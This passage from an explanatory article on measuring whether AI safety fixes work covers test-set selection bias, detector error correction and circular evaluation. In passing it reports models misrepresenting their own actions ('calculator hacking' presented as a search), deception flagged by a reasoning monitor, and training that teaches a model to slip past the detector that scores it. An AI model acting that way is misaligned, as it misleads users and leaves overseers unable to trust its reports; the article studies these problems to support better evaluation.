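| Violence | down 37% | up 1% |
| Harassment | down 35% | down 20% |
| Self-harm | down 35% | down 9% |

In all eight rows the test showed more improvement than users got, and in three rows users got none. (The researchers also tracked extremism, but neither model failed that test even once.)

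Some of the traffic figures are based on few failures. With about 200,000 conversations per model, the rates for hate correspond to roughly 76 failures before and 36 after, and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. The interval is wide, but it excludes the 87% reduction found in the test. The rise in sexual content, from about 106 failures to 177, is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

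Failure rates in real traffic can also mislead, because users change along with the model. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions during those weeks may account for some of this. A company that compares traffic before and after an update can mistake a change in what people were talking about for an effect of the fix. An A/B test avoids this problem because both versions serve the same pool of users in the same week. OpenAI didn't specify in its October post which kind of comparison produced the 65%.

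### Predicting failures in use before release

To estimate the real failure rate in advance, a developer can replace the hard prompts with ordinary ones, as OpenAI does when it replays past conversations with a new model. The replays predict the direction of large changes well, but a reader who wants to know how many failures to expect needs to know how far the predicted rates are from the actual ones.

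In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors are roughly ten times bigger. GPT-5.4's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

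The forecast for emotional reliance was also poor. It was 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. Across all 20 kinds of failure, the forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would not change. However, among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer than that assumption for 8.

Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as tools that behave differently. Changes in what users ask contributed much less. This is fairly encouraging, because a company can fix its own simulation more easily than it can foresee its users' behavior.

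A forecast of the new failure rate that could be off by a factor of 1.5 is accurate enough to check a claim of a large reduction, but not a small one. Suppose a developer knows the old failure rate and forecasts a 90% reduction. If the new rate is off by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true reduction is between 85% and 93%. If the forecast is an 18% reduction, the same error allows anything from a 45% reduction to a 23% increase.

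Outsiders who can't replay private conversations can use public ones instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of them. The failure rates estimated this way were off by a factor of about three on average for recent models, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Errors were far larger for six kinds of failure that mostly concern agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), because WildChat contains little such work.

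An outsider could use this to tell whether a chat failure happens once in 1,000 replies or once in 100,000, but probably not whether a fix has halved that rate. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to pick which of two models had less of a given kind of failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Very rare failures need another method. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at exactly that rate would still happen 12,500 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, estimates how bad the worst prompts will get as their number grows. It works in four steps:

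1. For each test prompt, estimate *p*, the probability that the model responds with the failure. Even a prompt that seems harmless may have a *p* of one in a million.
2. Turn each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads very small probabilities out along a usable scale.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
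4. Extend the line to a much larger *n* and read off the expected score of the worst prompt.

With 1,000 test prompts, the ten highest scores are the worst 1%. A straight line extends their pattern to the worst 0.001%, which a developer would expect to see about once in 100,000 prompts. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as hundred-year floods.

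The researchers tried the method on requests for help with making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a large error for judging a fix, but the forecasts may be good enough for deciding whether a failure will turn up at all after release.

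*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. If its method were applied to a benchmark of hard prompts, it would forecast what happens when users send many more prompts that are just as hard. The method accounts for the larger number of prompts in ordinary use, but it doesn't correct for a test whose mix of prompts differs from what users send.

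### When a small absolute reduction still matters

These adjustments can undervalue a targeted fix, because a rare failure can still affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied OpenAI's percentages to more than 800 million weekly users and estimated that each week 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million have conversations that indicate plans to harm themselves. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since passed a billion active users.

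When a system is used this heavily, even a tiny absolute reduction can prevent many failures. At 2.5 billion messages a day, cutting a failure from 3 in 100,000 messages to 2 in 100,000 would prevent 25,000 failures a day, a large benefit if each one encourages a delusion.

Some failures also do more harm than others. In the invented example, the fix prevented 450 failures on hard prompts and did not affect the 1,998 failures on other prompts. If a failure on a hard prompt did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, because the hard prompts came from people in crisis, the fix would reduce total harm by 87%, from 51,998 units to 6,998, where one unit is the harm from an ordinary failure. The benchmark's 90% would then be a far better measure of the benefit to users than the 18%.

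The factor of 100 is a judgment about harm that needs to be justified. OpenAI's figures cover responses but not what happened to the people who read them. Platformer hoped the company would publish data within a year on whether the harms themselves had become less common.

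## Checking how the test cases were chosen

Developers often build a failure test by collecting prompts on which an existing model failed. Almost any other model tends to look better on such a test, even if it fails just as often in general. Part of this advantage is due to chance, and the rest is because different models fail on different prompts.

### Why an unchanged model can seem to improve

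Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts. A model fails 2% of the time on 900 of them and 60% of the time on the other 100. The developer runs every prompt once and keeps the ones that fail. On average that leaves 78 prompts, 18 from the easy group and 60 from the hard one.

The developer then runs the same model again on those 78 prompts. The 18 easy prompts produce 0.36 failures on average and the 60 hard ones produce 36, so about 47% of the prompts fail. All 78 failed the first time, so the failure rate seems to have dropped by 53%, although the model hasn't changed.

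Cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Some prompts got into the test because they are hard, and others because the model happened to fail on them once, and most of those chance failures don't recur.

If *pᵢ* is the chance that the model fails on prompt *i*, the expected failure rate on the second run is Σpᵢ² ÷ Σpᵢ. If the model always fails on some prompts and never fails on the rest, this rate is 100% and there is no false improvement. If all 1,000 prompts instead had the same 7.8% chance of failing, the expected rate would be 7.8%, an apparent reduction of 92%. Selection therefore creates the largest false improvement when failures are sporadic.

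A significance test won't reveal the problem. In the example, about 42 prompts go from failing to passing, and none can go the other way because they all started as failures. McNemar's test would therefore show a highly significant improvement.

The remedy is to rerun the old model on the selected prompts and use the rerun failure rate as the baseline. Suppose a fix halved the chance of failure on every prompt. The new model would fail on about 23% of the 78 prompts. That looks like a 77% reduction from the original 100%, but it is correctly measured as a 50% reduction from the old model's rerun rate of 47%.

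Developers can also reduce the effect by running each prompt several times before choosing the test cases. If the developer ran all 1,000 prompts five times and kept those that failed at least three times, about 68 would remain, nearly all from the hard group. These prompts would fail 72% of the time during selection and 60% afterwards, so the false reduction would be about 17% instead of 53%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of this kind for deception. The company searched ChatGPT traffic and kept only conversations whose last reply was reliably deceptive when a model regenerated it, so a single deceptive reply wasn't enough to include a conversation.

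### When two models fail on different prompts

Rerunning the old model doesn't help if its failures are repeatable but the new model has different ones. Suppose the old model always fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and the new model always fails on another set of 50, with 10 prompts in common. Both fail 5% of the time. The comparison between them depends entirely on which prompts the developer puts in the test:

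| Prompts in the test | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 50 | none |
| The 50 on which the old model fails | 50 | 10 | down 80% |
| The 50 on which the new model fails | 10 | 50 | up 400% |
| The 90 on which either model fails | 50 | 50 | none |

The second row shows what happens when a developer collects the old model's failures, trains a new model and reports how it does on those failures. The test leaves out the 40 prompts that the new model has started to get wrong.

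One remedy is to select test cases using both models, as in the last row. Another is to use neither, for example by having people write the prompts before anyone has seen either model's answers. A random sample of actual use also works, and its results don't need to be reweighted to reflect ordinary use.

OpenAI combined some of these remedies when it tested GPT-5.5 as a coding agent. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company took unfinished coding sessions from its own staff, some with GPT-5.4 Thinking and some with an early version of GPT-5.5, and had both models continue each one. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehavior was of low severity. A test built only from GPT-5.4's known failures could easily have made GPT-5.5 look less misaligned than GPT-5.4.

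The advantage should be smaller when both models are newer than the ones whose failures went into the test, and the newer of the two can even score worse. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories on its challenging prompts for disallowed content, which come from earlier models' failures. On gore, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 13.3% to 29.7%, a statistically significant change.

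### The 37.3% fall on flagged conversations

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it claimed a 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims on "especially challenging conversations users had flagged for factual errors". The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* repeated the figure without them.

OpenAI disclosed some of what a reader needs. The baseline is GPT-5.3 Instant, and the test conversations came from users of the company's "prior models". OpenAI also warns that these conversations don't represent ordinary traffic. But it doesn't name the prior models, say how many conversations the test contains, or say whether anyone checked that the flagged errors were actually errors.

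Regression to the mean is probably not a serious problem here. OpenAI says it graded the models' responses to the same prompts and that scores for older models come from their latest versions. This suggests that GPT-5.3 Instant wrote new answers for the comparison, which is the right baseline. If OpenAI had used the answers that users originally flagged, even an unchanged model would have seemed to improve.

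It is harder to rule out that GPT-5.5 Instant has an advantage simply from making different mistakes than GPT-5.3 Instant, because that depends on which model's answers users flagged. If most came from GPT-5.3 Instant, the test includes many of that model's mistakes and few that only GPT-5.5 Instant makes. Suppose GPT-5.3 Instant still got 60 of every 1,000 claims wrong on these conversations and GPT-5.5 Instant got 38 wrong. That 37% reduction could occur even if the two models were equally accurate across all conversations. If most of the flagged answers came from older models, the comparison is much fairer.

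There is some evidence that selection didn't produce most of the improvement. If it had, the reduction should have been larger on the flagged conversations. Instead it was larger, at 52.5%, on the high-stakes medical, legal and financial prompts, which OpenAI describes as difficult but not as past failures. The two sets cover different topics, though, so this is only a rough check.

OpenAI's primary set for this evaluation consists of prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts. OpenAI reports a significant improvement on that set too and charts the results, but the announcement gives percentages only for the other two sets. The primary set is the better starting point for judging whether ChatGPT became more accurate on everyday factual questions.

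OpenAI also ran a test of flagged conversations on GPT-5.5, a reasoning model released 12 days before GPT-5.5 Instant. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but responses contained an error only 3% less often, because the new model made more claims in each response. The 37.3% reduction for GPT-5.5 Instant also counts claims, so the reduction in responses containing an error may be much smaller.

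### How selection has affected comparisons between models

Researchers studied this problem before chatbots became widespread. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used an algorithm called AFLite to remove easy questions from four language tests. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, deletes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. The researchers did this with each of 18 models and tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

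The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model. On one test, which asks whether a sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. But the models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering. A model tested on cases filtered with its own base model usually fell several places and never rose. Some of the reordering was probably noise, since the scores were now close enough for small differences to change the order.

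Phang and colleagues also looked at questions that people had written specifically to make a model called RoBERTa-Large answer wrongly. RoBERTa-Large later scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored around chance. Random guessing would score at chance, so RoBERTa-Large's extra deficit came from how the questions were selected. A developer who used RoBERTa-Large as the baseline could have reported an improvement by replacing it with random guessing.

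These models are small by current standards, but the same thing happens with newer ones. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exams for judges and showed models only the four options, without the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3%, against 25% for guessing. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku usually got right. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku's score fell to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6, which was not used to choose the questions, still scored 51.5%.

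GPT-5.6 is clearly better at this, since most of the other models stayed close to chance after Ovcharov corrected for their bias toward certain answer positions. But the selection of test cases had pushed Haiku's score below chance, so the 31-point gap between GPT-5.6 and Haiku overstates how much better GPT-5.6 is.

Selection may also help explain why OpenAI's challenging prompts overstated the improvement from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking in the comparison by Williams and colleagues. It can't explain everything, because similar tests had made GPT-5.1 look worse than it was.

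Sometimes selection makes little difference. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark that keeps a question only if it scores high enough at drawing out biased answers. The ranking of models hardly changed when the researchers varied the cutoff widely, or when they kept every question on which at least one of the tested models passed the cutoff, which resembles selecting with both models. These results suggest that the strictness of the selection matters little. They are weaker evidence about the choice of model, because the researchers didn't compare a set built from one model's failures with a set built from another's.

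Selection can also fill a test with faulty items. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions that excluded any question current models could answer correctly. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that gives the right one appears to fail, and the question gets through this filter.

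*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the official answers to 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam were wrong or physically impossible. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), researchers corrected or removed faulty items and retested eight models. The models' accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items that had errors in the question or the answer.

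A failure test that marks acceptable answers as wrong can make an improvement look smaller than it is. If 16 of 100 supposed failures were acceptable answers that the test would always mark as wrong, a perfect fix would show a reduction of only 84%.

### What tests built from failures are good for

Like other hard tests, these tests give developers more failures to count. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a random sample of 78 would produce about 6 failures, while the 78 selected prompts produce about 36 on a rerun. Hard tests also leave room for scores to improve. Phan and colleagues built their exam because leading models were already scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks.

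Testing a model on old failures is also the obvious way to check whether it still makes mistakes the developer knows about. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into tests. OpenAI reports that improving on those tests led to safer behavior in production. The company also added monitoring and changed the model's training, so the tests may not account for all of the improvement.

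OpenAI's test for gender bias shows how a developer can use deliberately difficult prompts without presenting them as ordinary use. It contains more than 600 prompts that drew high rates of biased answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. OpenAI chose the prompts to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the result by 10 before reporting it. OpenAI reports a score of 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant, about the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant. All three are newer than GPT-4o-mini, so the selection gives none of them an obvious advantage over the others. The division by 10 is less reliable, because newer models may show bias on different prompts, in which case the test would understate their bias.

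## Allowing for mistakes by the failure detector

Even with well-chosen test cases, the detector will sometimes misclassify an output, and these mistakes affect the measured reduction.

A detector can miss a real failure, or it can flag an acceptable output, which is a false positive. Suppose an old version of a model writes 10,000 outputs and 1,000 of them are failures. A fairly good detector might sort them like this:

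| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 800 | 200 |
| Acceptable outputs | 180 | 8,820 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the detector flags, here 800 ÷ 1,000, or 80%. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it does not flag, here 8,820 ÷ 9,000, or 98%. The developer sees only the 980 flags and reports a failure rate of 9.8%.

If *r* is the true failure rate, then:

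Flagged rate = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

The first term covers the failures that the detector catches, and the second covers the false positives. For the old version, the 200 missed failures and the 180 false positives nearly cancel out, so the flagged rate is close to the true rate of 10%. They no longer cancel out if a fix cuts the true rate to 1% and the detector stays the same:

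| Per 10,000 outputs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Real failures flagged | 800 | 80 |
| False positives | 180 | 198 |
| All flags | 980 | 278 |
| Share of flags that are real failures | 82% | 29% |

The flagged rate falls from 9.8% to 2.8%, so a true reduction of 90% looks like a reduction of 72%. The fix removes real failures but not false positives, which increase slightly because there are more acceptable outputs to flag by mistake. A perfect fix would still leave 2% of outputs flagged, so the measured reduction could never exceed 80%.

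The understatement is larger if the failure was already rare. With the same detector, a fall from 1% to 0.1% would look like a fall from 2.8% to 2.1%, a reduction of only 25%. Missed failures alone don't cause this problem. If a detector missed a fifth of the failures but never raised a false alarm, a fall from 10% to 1% would look like a fall from 8% to 0.8%, which is still a 90% reduction.

An imperfect detector therefore usually makes a fix look less effective than it is, if the detector is equally accurate on both versions. If its accuracy differs between them, it can make the fix look either less or more effective. Suppose both versions fail 5% of the time and the detector catches 80% of the failures, but it wrongly flags 10% of the old version's good outputs and only 2% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes more plainly. The flagged rate would fall from 13.5%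 to 5.9%, a 56% reduction, although the true failure rate did not change. The detector may also catch a smaller share of the new version's failures, for instance because the developer trained the new version against the detector.

### False positives when real failures are rare

Precision is the share of flags that are real failures, and recall is another name for sensitivity. OpenAI explains in a footnote to its October 2025 post on mental health that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag 99 who were sick and wrongly flag 9,999 who were healthy.

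OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary messages would produce that figure even if no messages showed such signs. The post doesn't give the detector's specificity.

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem with the judges that check its products for failures such as factual errors, flattery and mishandled signs of distress. A second judge re-examined 140,000 failures flagged over six months and failed to confirm 94% of them. The second judge could have been wrong, but a closer check found an even higher share of false flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of these judges raised 4,002 flags on a fixed set of 2,482 AI responses to invented prompts, and only 24 of those flags (0.6%) were real failures.

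The team rewrote many of the judges' instructions to have them flag only clear failures, changed the underlying model for some judges, and required most judges to reach the same verdict in several runs before a failure counted. On the same 2,482 responses, the judges now raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were real failures. Someone who saw only the number of flags would have concluded that failures had fallen by 98%, although the responses were the same.

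The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on this set, so the 43 confirmed failures are about one in 1,200. Across that many verdicts, judges with a false-positive rate of just 1% would raise about 520 false flags.

The two precision figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. The team also labeled only flagged responses. The new judges caught all 570 severe failures that the team invented to test them, but their stricter standards for flagging may let milder failures through.

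Rohlfs and colleagues also describe a day when the share of responses passing the factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% because a vendor had upgraded the model behind the judge, not because the products had become worse. A developer who compares a new model's score with one published months ago should therefore rescore the old model's outputs with the current detector.

Some false positives come close to being real failures. Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the model's false positives are rarely harmless posts and usually come close to breaking a rule. A rise in flags can therefore mean that users are seeing worse content, even if violations haven't increased.

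### Correcting the flagged rate

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the flagged-rate formula for the true rate:

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the old version's true rate is (0.098 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78, or 10%, and the new version's is (0.0278 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78, or 1%. If the detector is equally accurate on both versions, sensitivity drops out of the relative reduction:

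True relative reduction = (old flagged rate − new flagged rate) ÷ (old flagged rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Here the formula gives 7.02 ÷ 7.8, which is the correct 90%.

The correction becomes unstable when the flagged rate is close to the false-positive rate, because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the developer estimated the specificity at 98.5% instead of 98%, the new version's corrected rate would be 1.6% instead of 1%. At 97%, it would be −0.3%, which is impossible. The old version's corrected rate would stay between 8.8% and 10.6% across these estimates.

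One example is *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether the items that language models recommend are in a catalog. For movie recommendations, the paper estimated specificity from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Dobi and colleagues start correcting for false positives when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate. The example is far beyond that point, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a flagged rate of 2.8%. Dobi and colleagues also calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

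A reader can sometimes put limits on a reduction without knowing the specificity. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) describes a monitor that read two models' written reasoning in conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older model, o3, and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking, a 56% reduction. In a separate set of conversations, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. A reader can't apply that precision figure to real traffic, because precision depends on how common deception is in the set.

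The monitor's false-positive rate can't be much above 2.1%, or the monitor would have flagged more of gpt-5-thinking's responses. If the monitor was equally accurate on both models, the true reduction was at least 56%. Under the same assumption, a false-positive rate of 1% would put the reduction at about 71%. The monitor might have missed a larger share of gpt-5-thinking's deception than of o3's, which would make the reduction look too large. But OpenAI later found that gpt-5-thinking's reasoning was, on average, easier to monitor than o3's.

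### Estimating a detector's error rates from human labels

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, a developer can have people label some outputs and compare their labels with the detector's. These estimates add uncertainty of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for it. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected failure rate is:

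*s* = √(*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*a* + *r*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*b*) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

*F* is the fraction of the *n* outputs that the detector flagged, *r* is the corrected failure rate, *Se* and *Sp* are the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and people have labeled *a* acceptable outputs and *b* failures.

Suppose people label 1,000 acceptable outputs and 100 failures to check the detector in the example. The standard error for the new version is about 0.6 points, so the 95% interval around its corrected rate of 1% runs from zero to about 2.2%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity. With 10,000 labeled acceptable outputs, the interval would narrow to about 0.5% to 1.5%. The reduction is easier to estimate than the new rate. With 1,000 labeled acceptable outputs, the uncertainty in the specificity puts the reduction between about 81% and 100%.

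Published audits are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 labels to estimate the specificity of a model that decided whether items from two reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model got 91 right, or 97%, but a Wilson interval runs from 91% to 99%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their results by repeatedly simulating new sets of labels. An audit of that size could work for something common but would be nearly useless for a failure that happens 1% of the time.

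Lee and colleagues tested their method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used GPT-4.1-mini to predict the votes and corrected the resulting win rates. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a win rate calculated from the human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

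*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues at University College London and Google DeepMind, 2026) aims to estimate failure rates more accurately from a small number of human labels. Its method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and uses the labels to rule out implausible error rates. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when the researchers treated cases separately by the judge's confidence. The method can introduce bias if it rules out the true error rates.

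### When the detector is less accurate on one version

Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct every model's score can make a comparison between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge model, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the false gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49.

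Correcting each model separately avoided this confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points in Qwen's favor to 53 points in Gemma's. This is an extreme case, because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. But a developer can't know whether a detector treats two versions alike without labeling outputs from both.

A failure detector can have a good overall accuracy score and still make more mistakes on some prompts than on others. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examined an automatic scorer that looked for made-up claims in answers about nonexistent cities, films and scientists. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.92, but its false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on how the user phrased the prompt. Each phrasing had only 48 answers, so chance may explain some of the spread.

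Crayton then compared phrasings on 300 matched cases. According to the scorer, models made 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the user expressed confidence in their knowledge than when the user neutrally asked them to reconsider. The difference was only 2.3 points according to the reference, a second language model. Human labels would have been a stronger check, but the result shows that the difference between two reasonable scorers can make up most of a measured effect.

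### How to audit a detector

To check a claimed reduction, a developer can have people label a sample of outputs from both versions:

1. Run both versions on the same prompts and score every output with the same detector.
2. From each version, draw a random sample of flagged outputs and a random sample of unflagged ones.
3. Shuffle all the samples together, and remove anything that shows which version wrote an output or what the detector decided.
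4. Have at least two people label each output independently, using a written definition of the failure.
5. For each version, multiply the failure rate among the labeled flagged outputs by the total number of flagged outputs. Do the same for the unflagged outputs, and add the two results.

The unflagged sample is essential because every failure the detector missed is among the unflagged outputs. In the example, checking all 278 of the new version's flags would reveal 80 real failures. The other 9,722 outputs might contain 20 more failures, which would make the reduction 90%, or 500 more, which would make it 42%. Checking only the flagged outputs would give the same result in both cases. The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) formally requires every real failure to have some chance of being checked by a human.

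If people label 500 of the unflagged outputs and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate among them, or about 58 missed failures in all. The new version's true failure rate is then between about 0.8% and 1.4%.

The multiplication in step 5 matters because the audit deliberately samples a larger share of flagged outputs than of unflagged ones. An audit of the 278 flagged outputs and 500 unflagged ones would find about 80 failures in the first group and one in the second. Without the multiplication, the detector's sensitivity would appear to be 99%, when it is really 80%.

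Labelers who know which version is new may expect it to be better. OpenAI avoided this by hiding the models' names when 25 specialists compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 on requests for help with planning violent attacks. Seeing the detector's verdict can also influence labelers. The labeling form for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that its sample was too small to rule out an effect.

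People also miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports an experiment on a medical labeling platform in which labelers missed fewer rare cases when their feedback came from a more balanced mix of examples. Mixing flagged outputs in with unflagged ones may similarly help, because labelers then see failures more often.

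### When people disagree about what counts as a failure

Even experts are imperfect detectors. The psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, compared with the 50% expected if they had flipped coins. OpenAI calls this level of agreement "fair" reliability.

If every response had a right answer, and the clinicians were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, this level of agreement would mean that each of them was right about 82% to 87% of the time. Such raters would understate a reduction, just as an automated detector does. With a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, they would record a drop in the failure rate from 50% to 10% as a drop from 50% to 22%, so an 80% reduction would look like 56%. This may partly explain why the clinicians found smaller improvements than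 OpenAI's automated tests did.

Having several people label each output can reduce this error. At Pinterest, majority votes of three human reviewers had F1 scores about 3 points higher than single reviewers. But voting helps only if reviewers disagree because some of them made mistakes. If clinicians disagree about how a chatbot should respond to someone with a delusion, there is no single true failure rate. It would then be more informative to report the reduction under both a strict standard and a lenient one.

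## Checking whether the same detector shaped the training and the test

If a detector helped to build a mitigation, it can give misleading results on the new model's outputs, even if the developer carefully audited it on the old model's. Circular evaluation means scoring a mitigation with the same detector, rubric or test items that shaped its training data. A held-out test avoids this problem because its items and scoring were not used to build the mitigation.

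### How training can blind a detector

To train away a failure, a developer typically samples outputs from the old model, runs a detector over them, and trains the model to make flagged outputs less likely and unflagged ones more likely. Some unflagged outputs are failures that the detector missed, and the training encourages those too.

In the earlier example, the detector flagged 980 of 10,000 outputs but missed 200 of the 1,000 failures. Suppose training stops the model from writing anything the detector would flag and changes nothing else. The 200 missed failures are among the 9,020 unflagged outputs, so the new model fails 2.2% of the time. The detector flags nothing, so the developer reports a 100% reduction, although the failure rate fell by only 78%, from 10% to 2.2%.

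That model hasn't learned a new way to fail. The gap grows if the old failures come back in a form the detector misses. Training can stop a model from repeating the same wrong episode title forty times, but it doesn't teach the model the right title, so the model has to write something else.

If the detector raises no false alarms, the effect on the reported figure is simple:

Reported ratio = true ratio × (new sensitivity ÷ old sensitivity)

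Suppose the true failure rate falls from 10% to 5%, while the share of failures the detector catches falls from 80% to 20%. The measured failure rate then falls from 8% to 1%, an 87.5% reduction, although the true rate only halved. If the true rate had stayed at 10%, the detector's decline alone would have produced a measured reduction of 75%.

The formula also works backwards. These are the true reductions that could lie behind a reported 90%:

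| New sensitivity as a share of the old | True reduction |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 10% | none |

A moderate loss of sensitivity may therefore not be enough to explain a large reported reduction. For lost sensitivity to explain all of Liquid AI's fall from 10.2% to 1.4%, the detector would have to go from catching, say, 80% of loops to 11%. A reported reduction of 30% is easier to explain this way, since a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 56% would produce it.

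Training also penalizes acceptable outputs that the detector flags by mistake, so flags can become rarer while the model becomes less useful. For example, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that simple methods for making language models less toxic improved automatic toxicity scores but made the models worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, traced a similar loss to accidental patterns in the datasets these methods use to define toxicity.

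Automatic scores can also understate an improvement. Welbl and colleagues found that human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong mitigation, which suggests that many of those scores were false positives.

### How closely the training and the test can be linked

Developers can share more or less between the two stages. From the closest link to the loosest:

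1. The same rule. A script or a list of phrases picks the training examples and also counts the failures in the test, so whatever it misses in training it misses again in the test.
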